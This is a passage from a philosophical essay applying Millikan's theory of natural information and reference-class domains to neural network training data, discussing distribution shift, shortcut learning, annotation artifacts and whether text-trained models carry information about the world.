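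Scarantino replies that we can keep the word "correlation" here if we don't treat probabilities as frequencies. If a probability is the degree of belief that the evidence makes rational, the mitten raises the probability that Suzy is home, whether or not anyone has seen a mitten there before. But the examples are also a problem for Millikan's own criterion, since an animal that has never encountered a sign before has no samples of it.

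Millikan's book *Beyond Concepts* (2017) contains an answer, which uses the term "infosigns" for things that carry natural information. In *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts*, a set of chapter notes that Millikan edited, Bar-On describes the bomb's fizzing as an indirect infosign. The bomb's maker has never seen this kind of bomb explode, but he can work out what the fizzing will mean from a chain of causal correlations. The relevant samples are then the ones that support each correlation in the chain.

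The book also lists four conditions that an animal must meet to use a correlation as a sign. It must:

- live where the correlation holds;
- have systems that can recognise the sign;
- be able to collect enough examples of the correlation;
- be able to read other signs that might mark the boundaries of the relevant class.

The last condition lets an animal's abilities affect how strong a sign is. A fox might meet as many tracks in North Wood as in South Wood. If it can't tell the woods apart, a track makes quail only 50% probable for it. If it recognises the smell of pines that grow only in North Wood, a track together with that smell makes quail 95% probable. On Bar-On's account, an infosign is as strong for an animal as the correlation within the class the animal relies on when it interprets the sign.

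The conditions concern what an animal could do, whereas in 2004 Millikan required that the correlation had already influenced the use of the sign. In 2017 she described information as something an animal can find in the world before anyone interprets it, but she defined it in terms of the possibility of interpretation. Bar-On presents this as a compromise between Dretske, for whom information involved no interpreter, and the American philosopher Charles Peirce, for whom every sign involved an interpretation.

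### Where the two criteria disagree

Two criteria could fix the boundaries of a domain. On the reason criterion, a domain includes every case in which the same reason sustains the correlation. On the sample criterion, it includes only the cases that the animal or its species has met. The criteria agree at least on what the compass of a northern bacterium indicates when its ancestors never left northern waters, but they disagree about bacteria with less settled histories.

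Suppose the compass leads north-swimming bacteria to oxygen-poor water in 95% of cases in the northern hemisphere and 5% in the southern. If a strain drifts across the equator and 60% of its cases occur in the north, its compass is right in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%, of cases.

| Strain | Reason criterion | Sample criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Carried by a ship from one northern sea to another | Still in the same domain | No samples from the new sea |
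| Drifting back and forth across the equator | Two domains, with the compass right in 95% and 5% of cases | One class, with the compass right in 59% of cases |
| A million years in the same northern sea | Two domains, one before and one after the Earth's field reversed | One class that mixes both periods, unless only recent ancestors count |

The ship example supports the reason criterion. The strain's compass will probably work in the new sea, and not by accident, because the field lines slope down there as they did at home. A count of past cases can't explain that success. Strictly, it doesn't even cover the next, unsampled case in the home sea.

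The case of the drifting strain supports the sample criterion. Its members can't tell which hemisphere they are in, so natural selection acted on the combined result, and neither the 95% nor the 5% explains how they evolved. A compass that is right in 59% of cases would help only a little, and such a strain might well rely on it less than its northern relatives do. The same compass position could then be a strong sign for one bacterium and a weak sign for another from a different strain swimming beside it.

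The strain that stayed put shows that the sample criterion leaves open how far back the samples go. The Earth's magnetic field last reversed about 780,000 years ago, and before that a bacterium that followed the field in the same way would have swum upwards in northern seas. Mann's version counts only the instances of a stimulus that an agent met during its learning period and that contributed to its current strategy. This would exclude ancestors from before the reversal if selection has since produced a new strategy. However, Mann concedes that he has not explained what determines the learning period, or which interactions within it count as stimuli.

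One could combine the criteria by letting the samples determine which reasons matter and letting each reason determine how far its domain extends. The samples from the home sea pick out the downward slope of the field lines, and this reason also holds in the new sea, so the domain includes it. Combining the criteria would also help with the problem of describing reasons, since the stillness of the water would matter only if it made a difference in the cases that shaped the animal. The drifting strain would still have two domains, but it would fail Millikan's fourth condition because it can't detect any sign of the boundary between them.

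### Background data in place of reasons

Scarantino thinks that both criteria are narrower than they need to be. On his theory, a signal carries information only relative to background data, which are a set of propositions that someone may or may not know. A signal's being G carries information about whether something is F, relative to data d, if and only if

P(F | G, d) ≠ P(F | d).

Scarantino measures the amount of information in bits as log₂[P(F | G, d) / P(F | d)], which is positive if the signal raises the probability of F and negative if it lowers it. For the bacteria, let F be the proposition that the water to the north contains less oxygen than the water to the south, and suppose its probability is 0.5 before one reads the compass. If d places the bacterium in the northern hemisphere, the reading raises the probability to 0.95 and carries about 0.93 bits. If d places it in the southern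 hemisphere, the probability falls to 0.05, and the amount is about −3.3 bits. If d leaves both hemispheres equally likely, the probability stays at 0.5 and the amount is zero. Scarantino considers all three figures correct and thinks it makes no sense to ask which is correct independently of any data.

Background data can even reverse what a sign supports. Scarantino retells an example by the statistician I. J. Good in which you know you are in one of two worlds. One has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. If you think the two worlds are equally likely and the first bird you see is a black crow, the second world becomes about ten times as probable as the first. Seeing a black crow therefore lowers the probability that all crows are black from 50% to about 9%.

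Scarantino calls Millikan's appeal to samples "very insightful" but treats the frequencies in an animal's samples as just one kind of background data, along with others such as laws of nature and particular facts. For instance, a mitten on the path at 2 p.m. is weaker evidence that Suzy is home if you know that her violin recital ends at 3 p.m.

Scarantino also describes the reference class problem as historically a difficulty for the view that probabilities are frequencies, and he prefers to treat them as logical relations between evidence and hypothesis or as rational degrees of belief. That preference does not solve the problem by itself. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of the logical and subjectivist interpretations have their own variants of it. Scarantino's theory addresses the problem by mentioning data explicitly, but anyone who applies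 the theory to an animal must still decide which data the animal has.

He disagrees with Millikan more sharply about reasons. He used the silver coins in Goodman's pocket as his example of an accidental correlation that carries information, though he accepts that putting a copper coin there would not have made it silver.

The example works because we are already given that every coin in the pocket is silver, which covers the coin in question. Suppose instead that the pocket holds ten coins and you have seen nine, all silver. If no reason connects the coins with one another or with the pocket, you cannot infer anything about the tenth from the other nine. Millikan required such a reason because an animal is nearly always in this second position. The fox has met some tracks and must deal with a new one, without knowing that quail made all the tracks in the wood.

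The example is therefore of limited use to Scarantino. He wants a theory that explains how animals behave and learn, and animals rarely have the data that make an accidental correlation informative. Even with Goodman's pocket, we usually know that all the coins are silver because someone looked or Goodman said so, and both looking and testimony have a non-accidental connection to the facts.

Shea later gave an example in which the correlation does extend to new cases, but only by luck. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria. Someone who falls ill from green meat then avoids everything of that colour, including some leaves. In leaves, the same shade is a sign of a toxin that the plant produces against grazing animals. The person is right to expect the leaves to be harmful, but nothing about the meat made this likely. Counting meat and leaves together would give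 a strong correlation between the colour and harm, but there would be no single reason for it.

### The cost of a user

Dretske wanted information to exist independently of anyone who might use it, so that he could explain how minds develop from simpler physical systems that process information. If the definition of information mentions an interpreter, this explanation risks assuming part of what it is meant to explain. Millikan acknowledged in 2013 that her change "changes the game quite radically" for people with Dretske's hopes.

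Scarantino answers that something can be relative and still objective. A tree is climbable for a squirrel, and a car moves at 60 miles an hour relative to an observer, whatever anyone thinks. Dretske had compared the relativity of signs to people weighing less on the moon. These comparisons show that information for a user isn't a matter of opinion. But they don't remove the threat of circularity, because weight depends on a planet or a moon, not on a creature that weighs things.

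The circularity is probably harmless for simple organisms. On Mann's account, any agent whose success depends on some external condition could be a user of information about that condition. A bacterium that does better when it swims towards oxygen-poor water qualifies without needing beliefs. The circularity is a bigger problem for Dretske's account of knowledge, which relied on information that guarantees the truth of what it is about. Scarantino gives up the attempt to reduce knowledge to mind-independent information. The problem is smaller for Millikan, because she held in her 2007 reply to Shea that explaining why true representations lead to successful behaviour doesn't require mentioning natural information.

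On Stegmann's reading, Millikan's 2004 condition also makes it hard to explain how animals learn. The correlation between tracks and quail becomes information for foxes only after it has influenced them, so foxes can't have learned to follow tracks because the tracks carried information about quail. The 2017 version avoids this problem by requiring only that an animal could use the sign, but then one has to decide what an animal could do. For humans, who collect data together and pass them on, Millikan accepted that there is no way to determine in advance which correlations might serve as signs. She concluded that natural information is an open and pragmatic notion.

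In 2018 Shea published a revised definition that divides the work differently. An item's being in state F carries what he calls exploitable correlational information about another item's being in state G if there are regions such that, when the items are in them,

P(G | F) > P(G) for a univocal reason, or P(G | F) < P(G) for a univocal reason.

A univocal reason is a single reason that holds throughout. The probability must change in the same direction throughout the regions, so no region that spans the equator qualifies for the bacteria. A region can also be a collection of things instead of a place, such as one person's facial expressions during her adolescence. The definition also covers ranges of states, so someone who has learned from a few young trees that the number of rings matches a tree's age in years can date a tree with 42 rings.

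Shea now accepts many regions instead of looking for one correct one. A sign carries exploitable information with respect to every region, however small, throughout which the correlation holds for a univocal reason. For the star, northern waters are therefore as legitimate a region as the whole hemisphere. The reason behind the correlation exists whether or not any organism uses the correlation, which preserves part of what Dretske wanted. Only the relevant strength of the correlation depends on the organism, because it is the strength within the region where the organism operates.

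The choice of region depends on what one wants to explain or predict. To explain how a behaviour became established, Shea counts cases in the region where evolution or learning stabilised it. To predict whether the behaviour will succeed, he counts cases in the region where the organism will be acting. If a ship carries northern bacteria across the equator, their compass is right in 95% of the cases used to explain the behaviour and 5% of those used to predict its success.

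## Can a training distribution serve as a domain?

If a fox's domain is the wood where it learned to follow tracks, a neural network's domain would seem to be its training data. Whether a training distribution can be a domain in Millikan's sense depends on what "training data" means. It can mean the 10,000 pictures on the ranger's disk, the probability distribution that engineers assume they were drawn from, or the forest and the person who photographed it.

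### Earlier work on trained networks

No published work appears to apply Millikan's domains to training data, as this section does. Philosophers have applied other parts of her theory to neural networks, mostly to ask what the networks' internal states represent. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory analyses an algorithm that turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Mallory uses Millikan's idea that the consumer of a representation helps to fix its content, and concludes that the descriptive content of an embedding is a fact about the contexts in which the word appears. The embedding of "quail" would then describe which words tend to appear near "quail" in text, rather than describing birds.

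*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the features of language models represent co-occurrence statistics after the first stage of training, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats language models as scientific models and argues that they represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers construct.

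All three accounts link the network to text or to people's beliefs, but none of them specifies how far the relevant class of cases extends. Mallory assumes in *Representation in LLMs* that networks can come to represent their training data "or more general features of that data". These two options differ for cases outside the training data.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) defines natural information as lawful covariation and distinguishes it from statistical encoding, in which a state compresses regularities in a body of data. By this definition, most of what a network learns from its examples is not natural information. However, the definition is close to Dretske's original one. On Millikan's less strict notion, a regularity in data can also be natural information, provided that something sustains it.

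### The set, the distribution and the source

The sample criterion counts the cases that a sign's user has met, which makes the training set the obvious domain. The ranger's training program changed the weights in response to 10,000 photographs and nothing else. Suppose a hair was on the lens for 12 of them, and all 12 happened to show quail tracks. A network with enough weights may learn to treat the hair as evidence of quail. P(quail | hair) is 1 in the training set, which explains why the network would learn this. The training distribution doesn't explain it, because hairs settle on lenses regardless of the animal, so P(quail | hair) is 0.5 there.

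The training set does badly on the reason criterion because it is a finished list of examples. A reason for a correlation matters because it makes the correlation hold in cases not yet listed. If a photograph already has a correct label, nobody needs a sign to find out what it shows.

The training distribution does cover new cases. Statisticians have proved that, under certain conditions, a network that does well on a large enough sample will probably do about as well on further draws from the same distribution. But this doesn't give the fox the assurance it needs when it meets a new track, because the theorems assume that the new cases come from the same distribution and can't show that they do. Someone who has seen nine silver coins can infer something about a tenth only if a reason connects them. Saying that all ten come from one distribution assumes such a connection without identifying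 it.

Pictures from two forests can have the same distribution for different reasons. In the first forest, quail come into the open mainly when snow covers their food, while hares stay under the trees in snow, so tracks in the open snow are mostly from quail, whoever photographs them. In the second, both animals leave tracks in the open all year, but the ranger photographs quail in winter and hares in summer. If snow appears in 90% of quail pictures and 10% of hare pictures in both forests, and the pictures are otherwise alike, P(x, y) is the same for both. If a ranger with different habits takes over, the correlation between snow and quail continues in the first forest and ends in the second, which no calculation on P(x, y) could have revealed.

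An engineer could write the reason down, for instance as a causal model of what influences what. Such a model contains more than a distribution, and whether it is correct depends on the animals and the ranger.

The ranger's 10,000 pictures also don't determine which distribution to consider. They are a sample of that ranger's work in one year, of all photographs ever taken in the forest, and of photographs of tracks anywhere. These classes have different distributions, so anyone who speaks of *the* training distribution has already chosen a reference class.

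The remaining candidate is the source of the data, meaning the forest during that year together with the ranger's route, camera and habits. The source contains things that could sustain a correlation, but it also includes tracks that nobody photographed, so it is too large by the sample criterion.

| Candidate | Sample criterion | Reason criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Contains exactly the cases that shaped the weights | Contains no new cases for a reason to cover |
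| Training distribution | Covers cases the network never met | Gives probabilities without a reason for them |
| Source of the data | Covers cases the network never met | Contains whatever sustains each correlation |

On the combined criterion, the samples determine which reasons matter, and each reason determines how far its domain extends. The pictures in the training set identify the correlations that shaped the network, and their source, the forest and the ranger, determines how far each correlation extends. The training distribution is not a domain on either criterion, but it is still useful for describing how strong a correlation is within a domain once that domain is settled.

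### Many domains in one training set

The source is not a single domain either, because different correlations in the same pictures depend on different things. The network's weights and the way the camera records white ground make Unit 17 active when a picture contains snow. This correlation would hold in any forest until someone changed the camera. Toe shape correlates with quail wherever no other animal leaves the same print, perhaps only as far as the next river. Snow correlates with quail for as long as the ranger keeps the same habits.

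The following year, the colleague took pictures in all seasons, and the new pictures fell outside the last of these domains but inside the other two. The formula for distribution shift, P_train ≠ P_later, means that the distribution has changed, but it doesn't specify which correlations have ended. Asking whether an input lies inside "the domain of the network" is therefore too crude.

A training set can also draw on several domains for one correlation. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier to tell quail tracks from pheasant tracks in North Wood and South Wood, using 8,000 pictures from the north and 2,000 from the south. Quail made 95% of the tracks in the north and 5% in the south, so they made 77% of the tracks in the training set (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). If she had taken 5,000 pictures from each wood, the figure would have been 50%. Companies that build language models make similar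 choices when they mix web pages, books and computer code. The strength of a correlation measured over the whole mixture depends partly on the proportions they choose.

Training can produce a network that treats the two woods separately if the background of a picture shows which wood it comes from. Otherwise, the network is like the strain of bacteria that drifts across the equator. In that case, the 77% figure explains how the network came to answer as it does, even though it doesn't describe either wood.

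Filtering can create correlations that did not exist in the unfiltered data. Suppose that half of all web pages are well written, half are accurate, and the two properties are statistically independent. An engineer then removes every page that is both badly written and inaccurate. Half of the remaining well-written pages are accurate, but all of the remaining badly written pages are, so bad writing is a perfect sign of accuracy in the filtered data.

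The filter will keep having the same effect on new cases, unlike the irregular line around the pheasant tracks. So there is a reason for the correlation, and its domain is the pages that pass through the filter. But the questions people later type into the finished model are unfiltered, and in them bad writing is no sign of accuracy.

### Several stages of training

Engineers train most current chatbots in stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next piece of a text. In fine-tuning, it then learns from examples or scores that favour certain kinds of answer. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make fine-tuning central to their account of how such networks could represent the world. In a later blog post about the paper, they list helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy among the norms that fine-tuning enforces. They also describe robot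 models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of the robot's bodily states and movements.

Such a network has been trained on several sets of samples, and it isn't obvious which should count as its domain. Suppose the ranger continues training the image classifier on 500 pictures from all seasons. The weights leading into unit 17 barely change, so it still responds to snow. But the final unit's weight on unit 17 falls from 2 to 0.1, so snow now has little effect on the answer. The first-year pictures explain why the network has a snow feature, while the drop in that feature's weight is due to the 500 later pictures.

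A similar question arose about the bacteria whose ancestors lived under a reversed magnetic field. Mann answered it by counting only the learning period that produced the current strategy. Different parts of the classifier have different learning periods. An engineer who saved the weights after each stage can check which parts changed and when, which no biologist can do for a bacterium's ancestors.

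*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning redirects representation. The example also suggests a qualification to this thesis, since fine-tuning could change how later layers use a feature without changing what the feature responds to.

### Data that the network helps to make

In reinforcement learning, a network attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The updated network then produces the next attempts. The distribution of these attempts changes as the weights change, so the training examples do not all come from one fixed distribution.

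Suppose the ranger lets a network steer a camera drone and rewards it for each picture of a quail track. After a few lucky flights over snow, the network steers the drone only over snow. It then gets no pictures of quail tracks on bare ground, so nothing corrects this habit. If a domain had to be a fixed distribution, we couldn't say what the network's domain was. Under the sample criterion, the domain is the places the drone visited. Animals also influence which cases they meet, since a fox, for example, chooses much of its path.

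The reason criterion can also work here, provided that something outside the network determines the score. For example, whether quail have walked through a clearing does not depend on what the network predicted.

The situation is worse when a network's outputs replace the facts. Engineers often train one model on synthetic data, which another model has produced. Suppose an older network calls every track in snow a quail's and every other track a hare's. The ranger uses it to label the 10,000 second-year pictures. Half the tracks of each animal in these pictures are in snow, so half the labels are wrong. A new network trained on them will learn the perfect correlation between snow and the label "quail", although snow doesn't predict quail at all. This correlation is no accident, because the old network's weights produce it. The correlation's domain is wherever the old network supplies the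 labels.

The ranger might try to repair this by checking every label and deleting the pictures with wrong ones. That would leave 2,500 quail tracks in snow and 2,500 hare tracks on bare ground, all correctly labeled. But snow would then predict *quail* perfectly in the training set, while in the forest it still doesn't predict them at all. The check removes the old network's errors but not its influence on which correctly labeled examples remain. Developers of language models face a version of this risk when they keep only the model answers that pass a test and train on those. If a model succeeds only on problems of a certain style, that style will be associated with success in the new training set.

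### Two users of one feature

On Millikan's later view, information is relative to a user, and a feature in a network can have more than one user. The network's later layers and a researcher's probe both take the feature's activations as input. The relevant samples for the later layers are the examples that shaped them, while for the researcher they are the examples she trained the probe on.

Suppose the ranger's forest lies entirely below 1,000 metres. A researcher wonders whether the network contains information about altitude, so she collects 2,000 pictures from a mountain range, half of them from above 1,000 metres. Snow appears in 800 of the high pictures and 200 of the low ones. Quail and hares are equally common in her pictures, with or without snow. She fits a probe for altitude, and it relies on unit 17.

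| | Ranger's 10,000 pictures | Researcher's 2,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| P(quail), unit 17 active / inactive | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| P(above 1,000 m), unit 17 active / inactive | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.2 |

For the final unit, activity in unit 17 is a sign of quail, at least if the ranger's habits count as a reason. It isn't a sign of altitude, because altitude never varied in training. For the researcher, the same activity is a sign of altitude but not of quail. The figures don't conflict, because they describe different classes of pictures. But she would be wrong to report that the network has learned about altitude.

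*Representation in large language models* (2025) states a condition that rules out this mistake. A system can exploit a state's information about something only if its behaviour towards that thing can depend on the state in a way that fits the content. A map of Toronto meets this condition for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who can only use it to mop up milk. A researcher can test the condition by altering the state and watching the behaviour. Setting unit 17 to zero on a snowy picture moves the network's answer away from "quail", but the network has no altitude-related behaviour that could change.

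Millikan allowed for something similar within a single organism. According to Bar-On, she thought that perception may produce a lot of natural information that an animal's systems can't recognise or use, and that human systems may learn to interpret some of it later. Similarly, further training on mountain pictures with altitude labels could lead the final unit to use what the researcher discovered.

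The final unit may still count as a user even though it received only activations, never quail or labels. The training program compared the results with the labels. Similarly, no bacterium ever compared its compass with the oxygen in the water. Natural selection did the equivalent of comparing, and the samples count because they shaped the bacterium.

In larger systems, more parts could be the user of the information. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe systems that combine language models with external memory, tools and planning modules, and ask which part has the content. We can also ask which part uses the information. If engineers trained a planning module on different data from the language model whose states it reads, the module has the same relation to those states as the researcher has to unit 17.

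### From activation to text to world

If a language model learns from text alone, any information its features carry about the world must come through that text. Suppose a feature is active when a text reports rain at the time and place of writing, and 95% of its activations occur on such reports. Suppose also that 90% of the rain reports in weather bulletins are true. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 86% (0.95 × 0.9) of the feature's activations on bulletins occur on true reports of rain.

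In novels, the connection between activation and text may be just as strong, but the connection between text and weather is missing because there is usually no actual place and time at which the novel's rain could have fallen. In bulletins for pilots, the connection between activation and text may be missing instead. These bulletins are very reliable about the weather, but they abbreviate rain to "RA", and the feature might stay inactive on them. The whole chain holds only for texts on which the feature works and whose writers were in a position to know about the rain and reported it honestly. If a chatbot without access to any weather data writes that it is raining, its own sentence may activate the feature, but the chain still fails.

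Coelho Mollo and Millière think that such chains give language models the causal and informational connections that representation requires. People who write about the world interact with it, so the world affects what they write. The model is then "an additional link in the chain" by which people pass on information. They compare it with someone who has never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it after hearing or reading about it.

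*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees. It holds that models learn patterns in human language about the world but have no access to the world itself, because they can't compare a sentence with facts outside the text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* likewise denies that a model's uses of names belong to the chains of communication that connect human speakers with the names' bearers. It holds that the model's outputs can still be true because its designers intended it to produce true sentences, a role it calls a proper function in Millikan's sense. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a middle position, treating models' confinement to text as the main challenge but arguing that representation of the world remains a live empirical possibility.

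Millikan counts true sentences as natural signs, so on her account a reader can learn about the world from text as from other natural signs. A reader can learn of rain from a bulletin much as a fox learns of a quail from its track. In Bar-On's summary, hearers normally interpret such sentences without first working out what the speaker believes. If this is right, a pattern in language can also be part of a pattern in the world, and the contrast in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* is too sharp as far as information is concerned. The paper's remark about comparing sentences with facts is harder to answer.

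That remark is decisive under the sample criterion. A text-only training set contains bulletins but no rain, so it contains no samples of the correlation between them. It does contain correlations between texts, such as the tendency of reports of heavy rain to precede reports of swollen rivers. Mallory's conclusion that embeddings describe the contexts of words fits this criterion well.

The answer is different under the reason criterion. A large part of the correlation between reports of rain and reports of swollen rivers exists because rain fills rivers. The reason for the correlation in the training texts therefore lies partly in the world outside them, and the correlation will continue as long as rivers rise after rain and people go on reporting both.

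Bar-On notes that several different signs of the same thing can greatly strengthen one another. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters who work independently are each right 90% of the time, whether or not it rains. When both report rain, the probability of rain is about 99%. If the second copied the first, the probability stays at 90%. Web pages often copy one another, so a thousand pages that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

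A model may be able to rely on samples that other people have collected. In Millikan's 2017 account, whether something is a sign is relative to "an animal, species, or society". Readers have compared weather bulletins with the sky for generations, so a person who moves to a new country can trust the local forecast without checking it against the sky themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière's comparison with uranium treats the model as benefiting in a similar way. This seems defensible for information, which requires less than reference does, but only if the text reached the model through the practices that keep such reports true. Much of the text on the web doesn't meet that condition, though some does.

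Fine-tuning could give the model its own comparisons. If someone scores an answer about rain by looking out of the window, the score connects the answer with the weather, whereas scoring from memory connects it with a belief and adds a link to the chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasise that factual accuracy depends on how the world is, while *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that fine-tuning directs features towards human beliefs, and each description fits some scorers. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, observes that the standard positions differ partly in whether they grant meaning to language models in general or to chatbots trained on feedback.

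Text alone can suffice in one kind of case. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to networks that learn only to predict legal moves in a board game and come to encode the board position in a way that affects their outputs. Here the second link cannot fail, because a complete record of the moves determines the position. For most subjects, including rain, text does not determine the facts in this way.

### Large-scale prediction

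If domains are so numerous and their boundaries so hard to find, we might hope to do without them, and Roth and Tolbert offer the best reason for that hope. They call a model consistent with a reference class if its average prediction over the class is within a small margin ε of the share of cases with the predicted outcome. A model can be consistent with many overlapping classes at once. The naturalist would not have to choose between tracks beside ponds and tracks in North Wood, because a good model could get both averages right.

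Two models might be consistent with every class anyone has checked and still differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of cases. These cases fall into two groups, according to which model gives the higher probability, and at least one group contains at least a share ε/2 of all cases. Within that group the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so whatever the true average is, at least one model is off by more than ε/2. Correcting that model lowers its average squared error. Since this error can't fall below zero, the corrections must end, and the models then nearly agree on nearly all cases. For a margin of 0.05 and models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1, the procedure needs on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 examples.

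Two networks trained on the ranger's pictures could rely on different features, one on snow and the other on the shape of the toes. For a hare's track in snow, the snow network gives quail a probability of 0.9 and the toe network gives it 0.05. The first-year pictures include 500 such tracks, so the snow network's error is apparent at once, and the procedure corrects it.

Now suppose that the ranger had photographed quail tracks only in snow and hare tracks only on bare ground. Both networks classify every training picture correctly, so the procedure has nothing to correct. The following year, when snow appears in half the pictures of each animal, the networks disagree about half of all the pictures. With labels for the new pictures, the procedure would correct the network that gets them wrong, but by then the correlation between snow and quail has failed.

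Roth and Tolbert accept that the reference class problem remains for any individual prediction. They reject the suggestion that neural networks escape it because they learn so well from complicated data, and cite findings that equally accurate networks often disagree. Their procedure removes the need to choose a single reference class within a distribution, which suits a training set that contains many domains, but it can't determine how far any of those domains extends. To predict which of the two networks will be right next year, we would need to know whether the hare tracks in snow were missing because of the hares or because of the ranger.

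## Which correlations in training data hold for a reason?

Machine-learning researchers often warn that networks learn spurious correlations. Most of the correlations they have in mind persist for a reason, at least in some places, although the word "spurious" suggests accidents. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard example, in which a network sorts photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in the desert, so the network learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The correlation between cows and pasture still holds for a reason, because cows eat grass.

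### Four kinds of correlation

One can sort the correlations in a training set by what keeps them going.

| Kind | Example in pictures of cows | What keeps it going | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling accident | A speck of dust in six pictures, all of cows | Nothing | In the next pictures |
| Collection artefact | A farming magazine's logo in the corner | The people who collect or label the pictures | In pictures from elsewhere |
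| Narrow correlation | Green pasture | Cows eat grass, and farmers keep them where it grows | In barns and on beaches |
| Wide correlation | The shape of the head and body | Cows inherit their shape | In few places, such as a shop that sells model cows |

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we don't expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. That definition covers sampling accidents, collection artefacts and narrow correlations. On Millikan's account, only the first kind is accidental, because a reason sustains each of the others over some range of cases.

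*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) sorts spurious correlations in text by the process that produces them. The label may cause the misleading feature, a common cause may produce both, or someone may have selected examples in which the two occur together. In all three cases the correlation holds for a reason in Millikan's sense, rather than by chance.

A correlation can hold for more than one kind of reason. Suppose that the cows in some region spend 80% of the day on grass, but 90% of the photographs of them show grass. The odds of grass are 4 to 1 for the cows and 9 to 1 for the photographs, so photographers must be 2.25 times as likely to photograph a cow on grass as a cow elsewhere. If a camera on a timer replaced the photographers, the share of photographs showing grass would drop to 80%, and it would drop further if the farmers moved their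 herds into barns. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the correlation between cows and pasture to selection bias, which would make all of it an artefact of data collection, but in this region most of it would be due to the farms.

The choice of labels matters too. Most pasture has no cow on it, so in the world a green landscape makes a cow only slightly more probable. In the training set, a green landscape is strong evidence of a cow because every picture shows either a cow or a camel.

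### How accidents arise

A network can find accidental correlations because it has so many features to choose from. Suppose a training set has 100 examples, half of them cows, and the network could use any of 10,000 features that have nothing to do with cows. The correlation r between an unrelated feature and the label would be zero in an endless supply of examples. In a sample of n examples it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 here. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the normal distribution gives

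P(|r| > 0.3) ≈ 0.0027, and 10,000 × 0.0027 = 27.

So we should expect about 27 of the useless features to have a correlation with the label above 0.3 or below -0.3. If the features are independent and we add up these 27, each with the sign of its correlation, the total classifies about 96% of the 100 examples correctly. But it would classify only about half of new examples correctly, which is no better than chance.

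A small sample of fresh data is usually enough to reveal such accidents. In another 100 examples, each of the 27 features again has a probability of 0.0027 of exceeding 0.3, so most likely none of them will. Larger samples also make accidental correlations weaker. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.01, so a correlation of 0.3 would be thirty standard deviations from zero. About 27 features would still exceed 0.03, but correlations that weak are of little use to a network.

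This calculation assumes that the examples are independent. If 10,000 pictures show 100 animals, each photographed 100 times, the sample size for a trait such as a torn ear or a white forehead is only 100.

Engineers routinely hold back some examples to test a network after training. The test catches sampling accidents, but it usually misses collection artefacts, because the held-back examples come from the same collection as the rest.

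### Clues left by annotators

In natural language inference, a computer is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, false or neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for this task. For each premise they were shown, they wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

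Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done little better than always giving the most common answer, which is right 34.3% of the time, but it was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9%, while always giving the most common answer scored 35.4%.

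The clues came from the workers' habits. Words such as "nobody" and "never" marked false hypotheses, because negation is a quick way to contradict a sentence. True hypotheses often contained general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the instructions, which paired a premise about two dogs running through a field with the true hypothesis "There are animals outdoors".

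If new workers wrote hypotheses for SNLI under the same instructions, the word "nobody" would probably signal a false hypothesis again. The correlation therefore holds for a reason, and its domain is roughly the sentences people write under such instructions. In a newspaper, "nobody" doesn't signal that a sentence contradicts the one before it.

The domain of a similar artefact can include sentences written by machines. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports such clues in datasets whose hypotheses were written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on those of other models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share patterns that crowd workers' hypotheses lack.

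Stronger systems that read both sentences also seemed to benefit from the clues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 72.7% on the others. Deleting the easy examples does not solve the problem. If we remove every false hypothesis that contains "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a clue that the hypothesis is not false.

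A gentler remedy is to give such examples less weight in training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that dropping this reweighting lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points. A small difference is unsurprising if the test examples contain the same clues, because a network that ignores them loses an advantage.

### Clues from the hospital

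In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Labels taken from radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They measured its performance by the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

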